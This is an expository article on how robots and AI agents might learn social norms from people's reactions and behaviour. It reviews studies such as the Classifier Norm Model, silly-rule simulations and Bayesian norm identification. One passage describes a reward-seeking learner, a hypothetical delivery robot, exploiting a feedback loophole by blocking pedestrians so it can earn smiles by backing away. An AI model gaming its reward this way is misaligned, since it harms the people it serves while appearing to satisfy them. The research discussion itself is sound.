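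In conversation, people may not show their disapproval at all. For *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), Janssens, De Bock and colleagues recorded 40 people discussing recipes with a robot that interrupted, rambled, withheld information or made irrelevant remarks. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake. The best computer model could not predict their answers from their faces, although the same type of model recognised confusion well in clips of people who were obviously confused.

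Human judges did no better. Seventeen people watched 20 clips without sound and classified 56% correctly, while answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. If so, designers have a good reason to give bystanders a button, or at least to have the robot ask. The button in this experiment may have made reactions harder to see, since participants who could report a mistake by pressing it had less reason to show it on their faces.

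### Disapproval as a message

A robot that detects disapproval correctly can still use it badly. It could treat a rebuke as a penalty to avoid or as a message about which behaviour is right. In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) investigated which way people intend their rewards and punishments to be taken. Their 39 online participants trained cartoon dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. Participants saw each dog make one move and responded on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats.

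Many participants rewarded every correct step. A dog that takes these rewards as a message learns the route, but one that simply wants treats earns more by repeatedly stepping forward and back, and never reaches the house. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback with a loophole of this kind. In a later experiment, Ho and colleagues had people train a single dog over a series of simulated days. The trainers gave smaller rewards as the dog improved, but still rewarded the intermediate steps after it had performed perfectly for seven days in a row.

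A delivery robot that maximised smiles would exploit the same loophole. If pedestrians smile whenever it backs out of their way, it will get the most smiles by blocking them as often as possible and then backing away. A robot that treated the smiles as evidence of what pedestrians want would infer that it should leave them room.

The distinction matters especially for a machine, because a dirty look does not hurt it. *Punishment*, another study of how people interpret penalties, found that they expect a penalty that leaves the offender no worse off to work as well as one that does harm, provided it communicates something. This supports interpreting a rebuke by its content rather than its severity. But the participants who trained dogs had agreed to teach, which bystanders seldom have. Ho, Littman and colleagues found in *Showing versus doing* (2016) that people also behave differently when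 they are teaching a task than when they are merely doing it. An involuntary wince may follow different patterns from a glare meant for the robot, and a learner would need to tell the two apart.

### From one person's grimace to a group's rule

Even perfect face-reading would reveal only what individuals like and dislike. The viewers in the taxi experiment frowned at crashes because crashes cost them money. They all had the same stake, so their agreement is evidence of a shared interest, not a shared rule. Similarly, everyone in a queue may grimace when it rains, even though nobody has broken a norm. A norm also depends on what people think others expect, which the experiment didn't measure.

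The viewers also knew what each object was worth and had driven the taxi themselves in a practice round. A mourner who sees a robot roll into a chapel may have no idea what it is trying to do, and may frown out of puzzlement. The viewers were not bystanders either. They sat alone, with nothing else to look at and nobody to rebuke, so their frowns were not sanctions in any useful sense. Cui and colleagues built EMPATHIC to learn a user's preferences, and these limits don't undermine it for that purpose, but they mean its results cannot show whether a robot could learn a norm in the same way.

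An experiment could begin to separate preferences from norms by giving viewers opposite financial stakes. Suppose half of them earned money when the taxi hit a parked car and the other half lost money. If the viewers who profited still winced at the crash, their financial interest could not explain the reaction. It might come from a norm against damaging other people's property, or merely from sympathy for the owner. To tell which, researchers would have to ask the viewers whether they expected one another to object, and perhaps also compare their reactions alone and in company.

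The failure datasets have a different gap. Bremers and colleagues define an error as an action that does not go as planned, but many breaches of a norm go exactly as planned. If a robot drives through a funeral without hitting anything, a detector trained on failed tasks would not recognise a failure. Some direct evidence also suggests that norm violations are harder to detect. Janssens and colleagues describe an earlier system that recognised a robot's technical failures from people's head and shoulder movements but was less effective when the robot broke social norms. In some cases, the participants had not regarded the scripted violation as a violation.

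### Learning from people who obey

In a well-behaved group, there may be no rebukes to learn from. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* instead uses the behavior of people who follow the rules. It assumes the learner already knows what people are trying to achieve, such as a quick delivery, and looks for prohibitions that would explain why they pass up an easy way to achieve it.

The program first calculates how people with that goal would act if nothing were forbidden. It then compares this prediction with what they do to find places or actions that should be popular but that everyone avoids. It adds the prohibition that makes the observed behaviour most probable, recalculates the prediction, and repeats until further prohibitions hardly improve the fit. Without this stopping rule, it could fit the record perfectly by forbidding everything that nobody happened to do.

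Suppose the way through the chapel saves four minutes, and couriers would take it nine times in ten if they were free to. Three couriers in a row walk around instead. The chance of this is one in a thousand without a prohibition, and it is certain with a prohibition that everyone respects. A learner that had given a prohibition only a 5% chance would now put it at 98%. The silence of passengers in the Athens metro was far weaker evidence, because most people stay silent anyway, whereas couriers rarely give up four minutes without a reason.

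The method works only when people have a reason to break the rule. If the chapel route saved no time, we could learn nothing from the couriers' detours, and we could not learn rules against things that nobody wants to do. A mistake about people's goals is just as damaging, because couriers who walk round the chapel to smoke would look as if they were obeying a rule. Some constraints also don't come from norms. A locked door keeps people out of a chapel as effectively as respect for the dead does. Reactions could help to tell a physical obstacle from a social one, since someone who tries the handle of a locked door may get no scowl.

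The robot would also have to work out whether the rules for the people it watches apply to it. For example, a person may slip quietly into the back row of a funeral, but nobody there would welcome a delivery robot.

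## Agents that learn from public punishment: the Classifier Norm Model

An agent could infer a group's rule by pooling individual reactions. From a record of every rebuke in the group and what came just before it, the agent could learn to predict which behaviour members generally rebuke. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built simulated agents that do this. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They call their design the Classifier Norm Model. The agents are neural networks that play simple computer games only with one another, and they start with no norms and no knowledge of how the game works.

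### A game with a public record

The setting is a *Markov game*, a standard model of several agents acting in a shared world over many time steps. At each step the world has a state, such as the positions of all the agents and berries on a map. Each agent sees only part of the map and chooses an action. The current state and the agents' actions determine how likely each next state is, and each agent receives its own reward. The agents improve through reinforcement learning.

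Vinitsky and colleagues add punishment to this model. An agent has a *sanctioning opportunity* whenever it can punish another agent. If its next action is to punish that agent, this is a *disapproval event*, and any other action is an *approval event*. In their example, a driver on a motorway has a sanctioning opportunity with every car within earshot of the horn. Each honk is a disapproval event, and each moment without a honk is an approval event.

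The game then gives every agent a record of all these events. Each entry contains the identity of the potential punisher, the agent they could have punished, what the potential punisher saw beforehand (the *context*) and whether they punished. In the experiments, the context is a single image of the potential punisher's view just before the decision. One image is enough only because the agents carry visible traces of what they have been doing. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a child who has stolen a cookie and still has chocolate on its face. They suggest that self-driving cars could keep a similar record of honks and use it to adapt to the driving customs of different cities.

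### Predicting punishment and joining in

Each agent uses the record to train its own *classifier*, a neural network that takes a context and produces a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the group is to punish. Training raises the score for contexts that led to punishment and lowers it for the rest. Because punishments are rare, training gives the punished and unpunished entries equal total weight.

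Because of this weighting, a score above 0.5 means that agents punish in this context more often than they do on average, not that most agents would punish. Suppose that agents punish idlers at 6% of opportunities and workers at 4%, and have equally many opportunities to punish each. A well-trained classifier would give idlers a score of 0.55 and workers 0.44, even though agents rarely punish either.

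An internal reward then pushes the agent to punish as the group does:

*internal reward = +α for punishing when the score is at least 0.5, −β for punishing when the score is below 0.5, and 0 for not punishing*

In the main experiments β is twice α, so an agent loses more internal reward by punishing against the group's pattern than it gains by punishing in line with it. An agent never loses internal reward by not punishing.

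The internal reward doesn't encourage agents to obey the norm. They learn to obey it because other agents punish them for breaking it. A delivery robot built this way would scold people for breaking local rules, but would follow the rules itself only after people had punished it often enough. A more sensible design for a newcomer would keep the classifier, drop the reward for punishing, and have the robot use the classifier to score its planned actions before carrying them out.

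### How chance patterns harden into norms

At first the agents punish more or less at random, but random behaviour always contains some accidental pattern. If they happen to punish idlers slightly more often than workers, the classifiers detect the difference. Punishing an idler now earns a small bonus and punishing a worker carries a penalty, so the agents punish idlers more and workers less. This makes the pattern in the record clearer and raises the classifiers' confidence. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a *bandwagon effect*.

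Something similar can happen among people through language instead of punishment. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, participants passed on what they had learned to the next person in a chain. The first generation learned only that an action, such as eating poisonous berries, was inadvisable. By the fourth generation, participants concluded that the action was forbidden and that offenders should be punished. Teachers had increasingly left out the explanation and passed on only a command, such as "Don't eat the purple berries!", which learners tended to take as a rule.

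The bandwagon effect helps a group overcome two obstacles to working together. In the *start-up problem*, an agent gains little by working towards a goal while few others are doing so, especially if the others might choose a different goal. The *free-rider problem*, familiar from the public goods game, arises once most agents are working. Punishing idlers makes free-riding less rewarding, and punishing agents that work towards a different goal draws everyone towards the same one.

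### Berries and apples

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two games that have both problems. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berry bushes, and can replant any bush in another colour. The more bushes of a colour there are, the faster each of them produces berries, so a field of one colour yields three times as many as an even mixture. Agents earn 2 points for a berry of their preferred colour, which is red for half of them and green for the other half, and 1 point for any other berry. Planting earns nothing and takes time that an agent could spend eating.

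In Clean Up with Startup Problem, the agents eat apples, which grow faster when the amounts of two kinds of pollution are more unequal. If the agents clean up both kinds equally, they are no better off than if they clean up neither.

An agent in either game takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and can turn grey after eating without working. It punishes others with a short-range beam that freezes the target for 25 steps. A target hit again within 50 steps loses 10 points and is removed from the game for 25 steps.

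The comparison agents used the same standard learning algorithm, A3C, but had no internal reward for punishing with the group. Groups with the Classifier Norm Model earned more in total in both games, averaged over 20 runs of the harvest and 10 of the clean-up, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues show these gains as learning curves and give no single figure for them. In the harvest, the most common colour ended up on more than half the bushes on average. The agents fired the beam about as often as the comparison agents in the harvest and more often in the clean-up, so they did not earn more by fighting less and must have changed whom they fired at.

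Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If the agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on while punishing idlers, the classifiers learn to approve of blue planters, and the group keeps planting blue. As a rough estimate from the game's rules, if agents eat whatever grows as fast as it grows, a blue field earns them more than twice as much as an even mixture, but only two-thirds as much as a red or green one. A newcomer that learned from the group's punishments would plant blue too. It would avoid punishment and help the group earn more than it would without a norm, but it would also help keep the group from switching to red or green, which would earn more.

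### Removing parts of the design

Vinitsky and colleagues tested which parts of the model matter by changing one part at a time and running each version of the clean-up game ten times.

| Change to the agents | Effect on the group's total reward |
|---|---|
| The classifier keeps learning throughout | Rises sharply early on, then falls quickly |
| Each agent learns only from punishments it experiences itself | Better than the comparison agents, worse than with a public record |
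| Internal reward and penalty both set to 0.9 (normally 1 and 2) | Slightly lower, still better than the comparison agents |

The first result in the table, which shows what happens when the classifier never stops learning, is the most troubling. In the normal version, learning stops after 50 million steps in the clean-up and 100 million in the harvest. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why the result occurs but offer two explanations. Once nearly everyone is working, most of the remaining random punishments hit workers, so the classifier may learn to recommend punishing them. Or it may lose what it learned about idling, because nobody idles any more and the record contains no fresh examples. Under either explanation, a classifier that keeps learning may lose a norm because people obey it, but stopping its learning prevents it from following a norm that changes. The same tradeoff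 would apply to a robot in a well-behaved congregation.

The second result is more encouraging, because a robot in the street will rarely have a complete public record. An agent that learns only from its own encounters still gets some of the benefit, though having fewer examples probably makes its estimate of the norm noisier.

### Why pointless rules can be useful

The classifier learns whatever the group punishes, whether or not the behaviour does any harm. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) contrasts silly rules with "important" ones, such as speed limits, where one person's obedience directly benefits somebody else. Obeying a silly rule, such as a dress code, has no such direct benefit, though the people who follow it may care about it deeply.

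One example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A machine that used inverse reinforcement learning to work out how to make a good arrow might well leave out the smoked feathers as useless. But the other men mock one man for making longer arrows and decorating them with bright feathers, which is good evidence that the details are rules as well as habits.

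Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people judge whether their group still enforces its rules. In their simulation, each group has 100 members, some of whom punish violations and some of whom never do. When an important rule is at stake, the potential victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Members must estimate this share from their encounters. They can leave at any time, but one who leaves learns nothing more and so never has a reason to return.

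Suppose 60% of the members are punishers. A member whose estimate of 60% rests on long experience lowers it only to 59% after meeting one non-punisher. If something has shaken the members' confidence, the same encounter can lower the estimate to 40%, and a member may leave a good group. Encounters over silly rules provide more evidence at little risk, since nobody is harmed if the bystander does nothing. Among groups whose confidence had been shaken, where nine in ten encounters concerned silly rules and punishers gave up little by punishing, about 75% survived the first 250 time steps, with 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised.

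When the true share of punishers was only 40%, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was better for their members because they were worse off staying than leaving. When members were already confident about the share of punishers, silly rules had no such benefit and only made members worse off. In that case, groups with many silly rules shrank and collapsed more often if punishing was burdensome.

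A later experiment suggests that silly rules can also give a group practice in punishing. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained populations of 12 agents, eight of which played at a time, to collect berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries were poisonous, and from 100 steps after eating one, an agent earned only 1 point per berry. By then it had eaten so many other berries that it could hardly tell which one had poisoned it.

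In some populations, eating a pink berry was taboo. An agent that ate one was marked by a change of colour that the other agents could see but it could not. Any agent that was punished lost 35 points, and the punisher gained 15 if the target was marked or lost 20 if it was not. Other populations had the same taboo and a second one against a harmless berry, and a third set had no taboos.

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo against it, because the punishment came soon after the offence. Agents with an additional, silly taboo earned even more during the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a clear advantage in the fourth (p = 0.0005) and fifth (p = 0.003). The advantage in the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

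Their explanation is that the skill of punishing carries over from one rule to another, because an agent has to spot an offender, chase it and aim, whichever berry it ate. To obey, an agent has to learn to recognise each forbidden berry separately. A second taboo produces more offenders early on, so the agents get more practice at punishing and soon do it quickly and reliably, which makes it easier for everyone to learn what to avoid. Later in training, the agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than the agents with one, although twice as many kinds were forbidden.

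Köster and colleagues tested agents one at a time in a room that was empty except for one object. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish a marked agent and slower to approach a poisonous berry. However, the researchers had built in both the marks and the reward for punishing. They also note that their result does not prove that human societies have silly rules for this reason.

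The practice effect matters little for a robot at a funeral, because the mourners already know how to rebuke people. The argument from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is more relevant, because a robot that sees somebody correct a small breach of the dress code learns, before it has broken an important rule, that people here enforce their rules. They also ask whether large numbers of machines that ignored silly rules would deprive people of the same information.

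A robot should still try to tell the two kinds of rule apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that silly rules can vary from place to place for no reason, whereas important ones usually vary only for a reason. When an agent can't obey every rule, it should give up the silly ones first, but it can easily misjudge which rules are silly. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes communities in Latin America that add ash to the pot when they cook maize. Most of the cooks can only explain it as tradition, but the ash makes a vitamin in the maize easier to absorb and so helps prevent pellagra, which can be fatal.

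### What the model takes for granted

All the agents in the berry and apple games start learning together, so none of them is a newcomer to a group with settled norms. The classifier might still work for a newcomer, but only where the model's assumptions roughly hold.

The public record is the most demanding of these. A fleet of delivery robots could share a log of every rebuke any of them received, but the agents' record also contains what each punisher saw before acting. A robot that films a man scowling in its direction cannot see what he sees, and he may be looking at the person behind it. People also spread news of offences through gossip, but without the images.

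The agents also know exactly which actions count as sanctions. This causes errors even in the games, because agents also use the sanctioning beam to drive rivals away from food, and those attacks are recorded as disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that their classifiers may at first have learned a rule as crude as "zap an agent if it might compete with you" for a berry. Drivers, too, honk both to warn and to scold, and a robot that treated every honk as a rebuke would mistake being in danger for breaking a norm.

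Treating restraint as approval seems even less realistic, because most witnesses in the Athens metro said nothing to a litterer. In the games, an agent that is busy eating also counts as approving of everyone within range. The equal weighting in training partly compensates for this, because a classifier can flag an offence that only 4% of witnesses rebuke, provided they rebuke other things less. But its output then depends on what else is in the record. It would flag littering in a record of otherwise ordinary walking and talking, but would label it acceptable in a record made up equally of littering and blocked escalators, which drew far more rebukes.

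Finally, the offence has to be visible in a single image. The agents' colours ensure this in the games, but they also let the classifier learn which agents look guilty instead of which behaviour is wrong. In an earlier version of the harvest, agents that had little left to plant kept recolouring berries so that others would not mistake them for idlers. Vinitsky and colleagues changed the colour rules to stop this, and propose that a future classifier take short video clips as input. That would help with a rule such as "don't walk in during the eulogy", which depends on the order of events, but the classifier would still produce only a score, without stating the rule.

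## Inferring the rule itself: Bayesian norm learning

If a robot has only a score for each scene, nobody can tell which rule it is following or correct that rule. A robot that holds the rule "do not cross the courtyard during a ceremony" can apply it in a courtyard it has never seen, and a member of the congregation can tell it that the rule is wrong. Researchers who study multi-agent systems (groups of interacting programs) call the search for such rules *norm identification*.

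*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) surveys fifteen years of this work and distinguishes agents that learn by watching others, by trying things out and by asking. Watching is safe but reveals few prohibitions when everyone complies. Agents that try things out have to break rules to find them, and agents that ask are the hardest to build well. None of the surveyed methods used audio or video, so they do not address how to recognise a frown.

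### Working backwards from rebukes

In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (2013), Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues built an agent that looks for the causes of rebukes. In their simulated park, agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter, and a few of them yell at litterers. The observing agent already knows that a yell is a sanction. Whenever it sees one, it saves the few actions that came just before.

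In one worked example, littering came before all ten rebukes. So did eating, presumably because agents eat before they have anything to drop. Walking came before only four. An agent that suspects any action that came before at least half of the rebukes would therefore suspect both eating and littering. It then asks a neighbour about each in turn.

The agent relies heavily on asking questions. It examines only what came before rebukes, so it ignores the best evidence that eating is innocent, which is that many agents eat, use a bin and aren't rebuked. In a simulation with 100 agents, four of them punishers, every agent had identified the norm by round 7 if it could ask anyone who already knew it, but not until round 91 if it had to ask a punisher. Savarimuthu and colleagues don't have newcomers ask for all the rules on arrival, because the list could be long and the neighbour could lie.

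Their agent deletes a norm when it no longer sees sanctions for it. Sanctions may stop because the punishers have left or because everyone now obeys. If everyone obeys, the agent forgets a norm that is still in force, and someone has to sanction the agent before it learns the norm again. The Classifier Norm Model may forget norms in the same way.

In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2013), Oren and Meneguzzi inferred rules from the situations that agents always avoid or always bring about, rather than from sanctions. The simplest form of their method works only if everyone complies, so a single offender can cause it to miss a rule.

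### Weighing routes and rebukes together

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), combined the two kinds of evidence. Their agents travel through a network of 35 points, and the candidate rules are of the form "never visit this point" or "after this point, go straight to that one". For each candidate, the observer keeps the odds that the rule is in force, compared with there being no rules at all. Every journey it sees changes the odds:

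*new odds = old odds × P(route | rule) / P(route | no rule) × P(rebukes | rule) / P(rebukes | no rule)*

To calculate the first ratio, the observer must know where the traveller is going and which routes lead there. The observer also assumes that a certain share of travellers choose among the permitted routes and the rest among all routes. The second ratio allows for unjustified rebukes and for violations that nobody sees or punishes.

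In the experiments, unjustified rebukes followed 1% of steps, and about 98% of violations drew a justified rebuke. With these figures, one rebuke multiplies the odds that a rule explaining it exists by about 98, and silence after an apparent violation divides them by about 50. Real bystanders are far less reliable. In the Athens metro, passengers rebuked only 4% of littering violations. At that rate, a rebuke would multiply the odds by about 5, and silence would barely change them.

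After watching 20 journeys, 1% of which ignored the rules, the agent chose compliant routes about 65% of the time, and its inferred rules allowed 96% of the routes that the real rules permitted. When no traveller tried to comply, these figures fell only to 57% and 74%. The two earlier methods inferred so many false rules that they allowed at most about 5% of the permitted routes. Cranefield and colleagues note that they tested all the methods on the kinds of rule that their own can express, which may have disadvantaged the others.

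### A robot at the edge of a courtyard

The same arithmetic applies to a robot that has to get past a funeral in a courtyard. The numbers are illustrative. The robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that a rule forbids crossing during the ceremony. It expects a person to take the long way round with probability 0.9 if the rule holds and 0.5 if it doesn't, since some people like the longer path. If someone crosses, it expects a glare with probability 0.4 if the rule holds and 0.05 if it doesn't.

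A probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each person who takes the long way multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so six people multiply them by about 34, to 8.5, which is a probability of just under 0.90. Then a tourist who plainly doesn't know the place walks across, and somebody glares. The glare multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.05, or 8, which raises the probability to about 0.99.

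| What the robot has seen | Probability that the rule holds |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 |
| Six people take the long way | 0.89 |
| Six people take the long way, then someone glares at a tourist who crosses | 0.99 |
| Only the glare at the tourist | 0.67 |
| Only a tourist who crosses without any reaction | 0.14 |

A single glare more than triples the robot's initial estimate, whereas silence is weak evidence, as it was in the Athens metro.

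A local who crosses is evidence against the rule, so it matters that the person crossing is a tourist. People also treat violations as evidence against a norm. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) told 200 Americans about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops some paper. The participants' belief in a norm fell after the violation and rose again if a witness objected.

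In the courtyard, a local would cross with probability 0.1 if the rule holds and 0.5 if it doesn't. The crossing therefore divides the odds by five before the glare multiplies them by eight, and the robot ends at 0.93 instead of 0.99. If it had seen nobody take the long way, it would end at only 0.29. The robot's own crossing is no evidence about the rule, because the robot didn't know the rule. A glare at the robot therefore multiplies the odds by the full eight, unless it comes from someone who would glare at any robot.

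The calculation also assumes that the six people decided independently. If they were one family following a grandmother, the robot saw only one decision, and its estimate should rise only to 0.31.

### Norms as functions

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) presents agents that learn several norms at once and act on them. It defines a norm as a function that takes an agent's history of situations and actions and returns 0 if the agent has complied with the norm and 1 if it has violated it.

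Their *norm-augmented Markov game* is an ordinary Markov game with two additions. Each agent has beliefs about which norms everyone follows nearly all the time, and it bears a cost when it breaks a norm that it believes in:

*reward with norms = ordinary reward − the sum, over all norms the agent breaks, of (probability that the norm holds × cost of breaking it)*

Unlike the internal reward in the Classifier Norm Model, this cost gives the agent a reason to obey.

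The norms are explicit rules, either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition specifies a type of action and an effect it must not have, such as moving onto a square that holds apples and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% polluted, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. At a funeral, "do not cross the courtyard" would be a prohibition and "stand still until the coffin has passed" an obligation.

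An agent normally pursues its own reward while obeying the prohibitions. When something triggers an obligation, the agent sets its own reward aside and plans how to reach the required goal. If several obligations apply, it deals with them in the order they arose.

### Learning from what others give up

Each learner assumes that the other agents all know one shared set of norms and pursue their own interests within it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that this is often false, since the others may be unsure of the norms too. But the assumption lets the learner pool evidence from all of them without working out what each one believes. If an agent passes up an apple within easy reach, a norm may be the reason. The learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as in the taxi experiment, but it infers sets of norms rather than reward functions, and its evidence is actions rather than reactions.

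The learner uses its own planning program to estimate how probable an action is under a set of norms. It calculates how valuable each possible action would be to an agent bound by those norms, and assumes that agents choose more valuable actions more often. Violations are therefore improbable but still possible.

The experiments have 68 candidate norms, and any combination of them could be in force. That makes about 300 billion billion combinations, too many for an exact calculation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore use a *mean-field approximation*, which keeps a separate probability for each norm and updates it as if that norm were the only one. The learner then tracks 68 probabilities instead of one for every combination.

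The drawback is that the approximation does not weigh rival explanations against each other. Suppose the robot's candidate rules include "do not cross during a ceremony", "do not cross on Wednesdays" and "never cross". Each would explain why six people took the long way on a Wednesday during a funeral, so the approximation raises the probability of all three. An exact calculation would account for the fact that one rule is enough to explain the detour, so evidence for one would count against the others.

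### Acting on an uncertain rule

The agents use one of two methods to decide which norms to follow. With *thresholding*, an agent follows every norm whose probability has reached a fixed level (0.95 in the experiments). With *sampling*, it draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, follows them for 10 or 15 steps and then draws again. Sampling makes agents try out norms they are unsure about, which can help a group settle on shared ones.

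Neither method would suit the courtyard robot. After seeing six people take the long way, it puts the probability of the rule at 0.89, so with a threshold of 0.95 it would drive through the funeral. With sampling, it would do so about one time in ten. Both methods avoid comparing expected losses, which is difficult for many norms at once but easy for a single one. If the robot loses 4 points by taking the long way and 50 by disturbing a funeral, it should take the long way whenever the probability of the rule exceeds 8%. It should therefore do so even before it has seen anyone else take that route.

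### What a newcomer learned in 300 steps

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their agents in a game about apples and a river. Apples grow back faster where more of them are left, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". Three experienced agents followed five norms, which included leaving other agents' apples alone, cleaning the river and paying the cleaner. A newcomer joined them for 300 steps, initially giving each of the 68 candidate norms a 5% probability. The researchers ran each version of the experiment 13 times.

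The newcomer learned most of the five norms within the 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps needed by *model-free* agents, which learn by trial and error without a model of how their world works. That figure comes from other studies rather than a direct comparison. The newcomer also had large advantages: it could already plan, saw everything the others did and had a list of possible norms that included the right ones. It also needed more computation at each step. Learning in few steps still matters, because a robot at an hour-long funeral cannot make millions of attempts.

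The newcomer also came to believe in many norms that did not exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. That share had been 47% after 75 steps, so more evidence did not fix the problem. Copying behaviour that no norm requires is called *over-imitation*.

Some of the false norms were near-duplicates of real ones, such as a duty to clean the river at a slightly different level of dirt, and the mean-field approximation could not rule them out. Others came from coincidence. The newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty, and it concluded that moving then was forbidden.

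The newcomer made the opposite mistake about the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, giving it a probability of only 0.4 even after 300 steps. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed to catch up in time, which the newcomer took as evidence that the duty did not exist. A robot that hears a baby crying throughout a funeral could similarly conclude that nobody there has to be silent.

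### Norms that outlive the agents

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether norms survive when a group's members change. They gave agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer that knew no norms. The group had six agents, two in each role, and three of them knew the norms at the start.

The prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, since a newcomer had five others to watch. The obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, because each applied to a single role and a newcomer had only one agent to learn it from. Sampling probably made this worse. Agents redrew their norms every 10 steps and abandoned an obligation midway if they did not draw it again, which left the next newcomer with less to learn from.

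None of these experiments included sanctions, so the newcomers learned only from what others did. They obeyed because the researchers had given them an aversion to disobeying. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose adding sanctions, which would provide evidence of a norm and a motive to follow it. In the courtyard example, one glare is stronger evidence of a norm than three people taking the long way.

### Rules that nobody listed

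A Bayesian learner cannot discover a rule that is missing from its candidates. If the real rule in the courtyard is "do not pass between the family and the coffin", a robot that has considered only "do not cross during a ceremony" will probably adopt that rule and take needless detours. If the real rule is "lower your voice near the door", the robot will never find it.

*Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaced the list with a grammar that can generate endlessly many rules and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability. The program starts from a random rule, changes part of it at random, and tends to keep changes that explain the observed behaviour better. It was tested on simulated robot arms that moved coloured blocks between zones. The program identified the true rule, or an equivalent one, as long as the robots ignored the rule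 no more than 25% of the time. Above that, "no norm" sometimes seemed the better explanation. The test used only one true rule, and the program was given the rate at which the robots ignored it. The grammar could only express rules about blocks, colours, shapes, zones and moves.

Ordinary language has no such limit, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the initial probabilities. *Language and Experience* (2025) uses a language model for a related purpose in a Bayesian learner of game rules. The model estimates how likely a player who believed a given set of rules would be to offer a particular piece of advice, which lets the learner treat advice as evidence. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose norms in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list.

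In *Reading the Room* (2026), the newcomer is a language model. It writes down a guess at the norm, looks for counterexamples, determines whether the guess was too broad, too narrow or based on the wrong feature, and rewrites it. It reports the revised rule and its sources but no probability, so a robot built this way could not weigh the chance that the rule is wrong against the harm a mistake would do. The researchers also tell the model that the norm concerns surface conventions such as symbols and formatting, which narrows the search considerably.

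Current systems still miss many norms, even in software projects, where most of the relevant behaviour is recorded. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) reports norms extracted from 14 software packages. Of 600 sampled norms, 75% were correct, but the extracted norms fully covered only 52.5% of a reference set of 160. A language model may have learned a convention from its training data instead of inferring it, which is a good reason to test models on invented rules, as *NormGym* (2026) does.

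### Mixed crowds and mistaken motives

The assumption that everyone shares the same norms fails when groups with different norms use the same space. Suppose the courtyard also belongs to an office building. Six mourners take the long way, and then six office workers cut across. Each crossing divides the odds by five, so the robot's estimate falls from 0.89 to less than 0.001, although the rule still holds for the mourners.

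Separate rules for each group would solve this if the robot could tell the groups apart. Agents in the apple game could do so because each agent's appearance showed its role. A robot with only one person to watch may not even be able to tell a group's norm from a personal one, which Alcaraz describes as an open problem.

The assumption can also create norms where none existed. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put together three agents that had no norms, the agents tried out possible norms, watched one another and came to agree on several. Many were silly rules, and one of the most common was not to move while facing east. Delivery robots that learned from each other could likewise mistake one robot's hesitation for a local custom.

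Mistaking people's motives, as with the couriers who walk round the chapel to smoke, can greatly change the result. The courtyard robot assumed that half of all people would take the long way even without a rule. If the long way is shady and 85% of people prefer it anyway, the six people who took it should raise the robot's estimate only from 0.20 to 0.26, not to 0.89. Human observers seem to take such preferences into account. In Tan and Ong's study, a model that included both norms and desires correlated at 0.94 with people's judgments. Without desires, the correlations were only 0.38 for the tray and 0.46 for the litter. The robot can measure this preference instead of assuming it, by counting how many people take the long way on a day without a funeral.

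## Tests with invented rules: NormGym and the community debate

Researchers can use invented rules to test whether a language model infers a norm from the group around it instead of recalling it from training data. Radkani and colleagues used the same method with people by asking them about "daxing".

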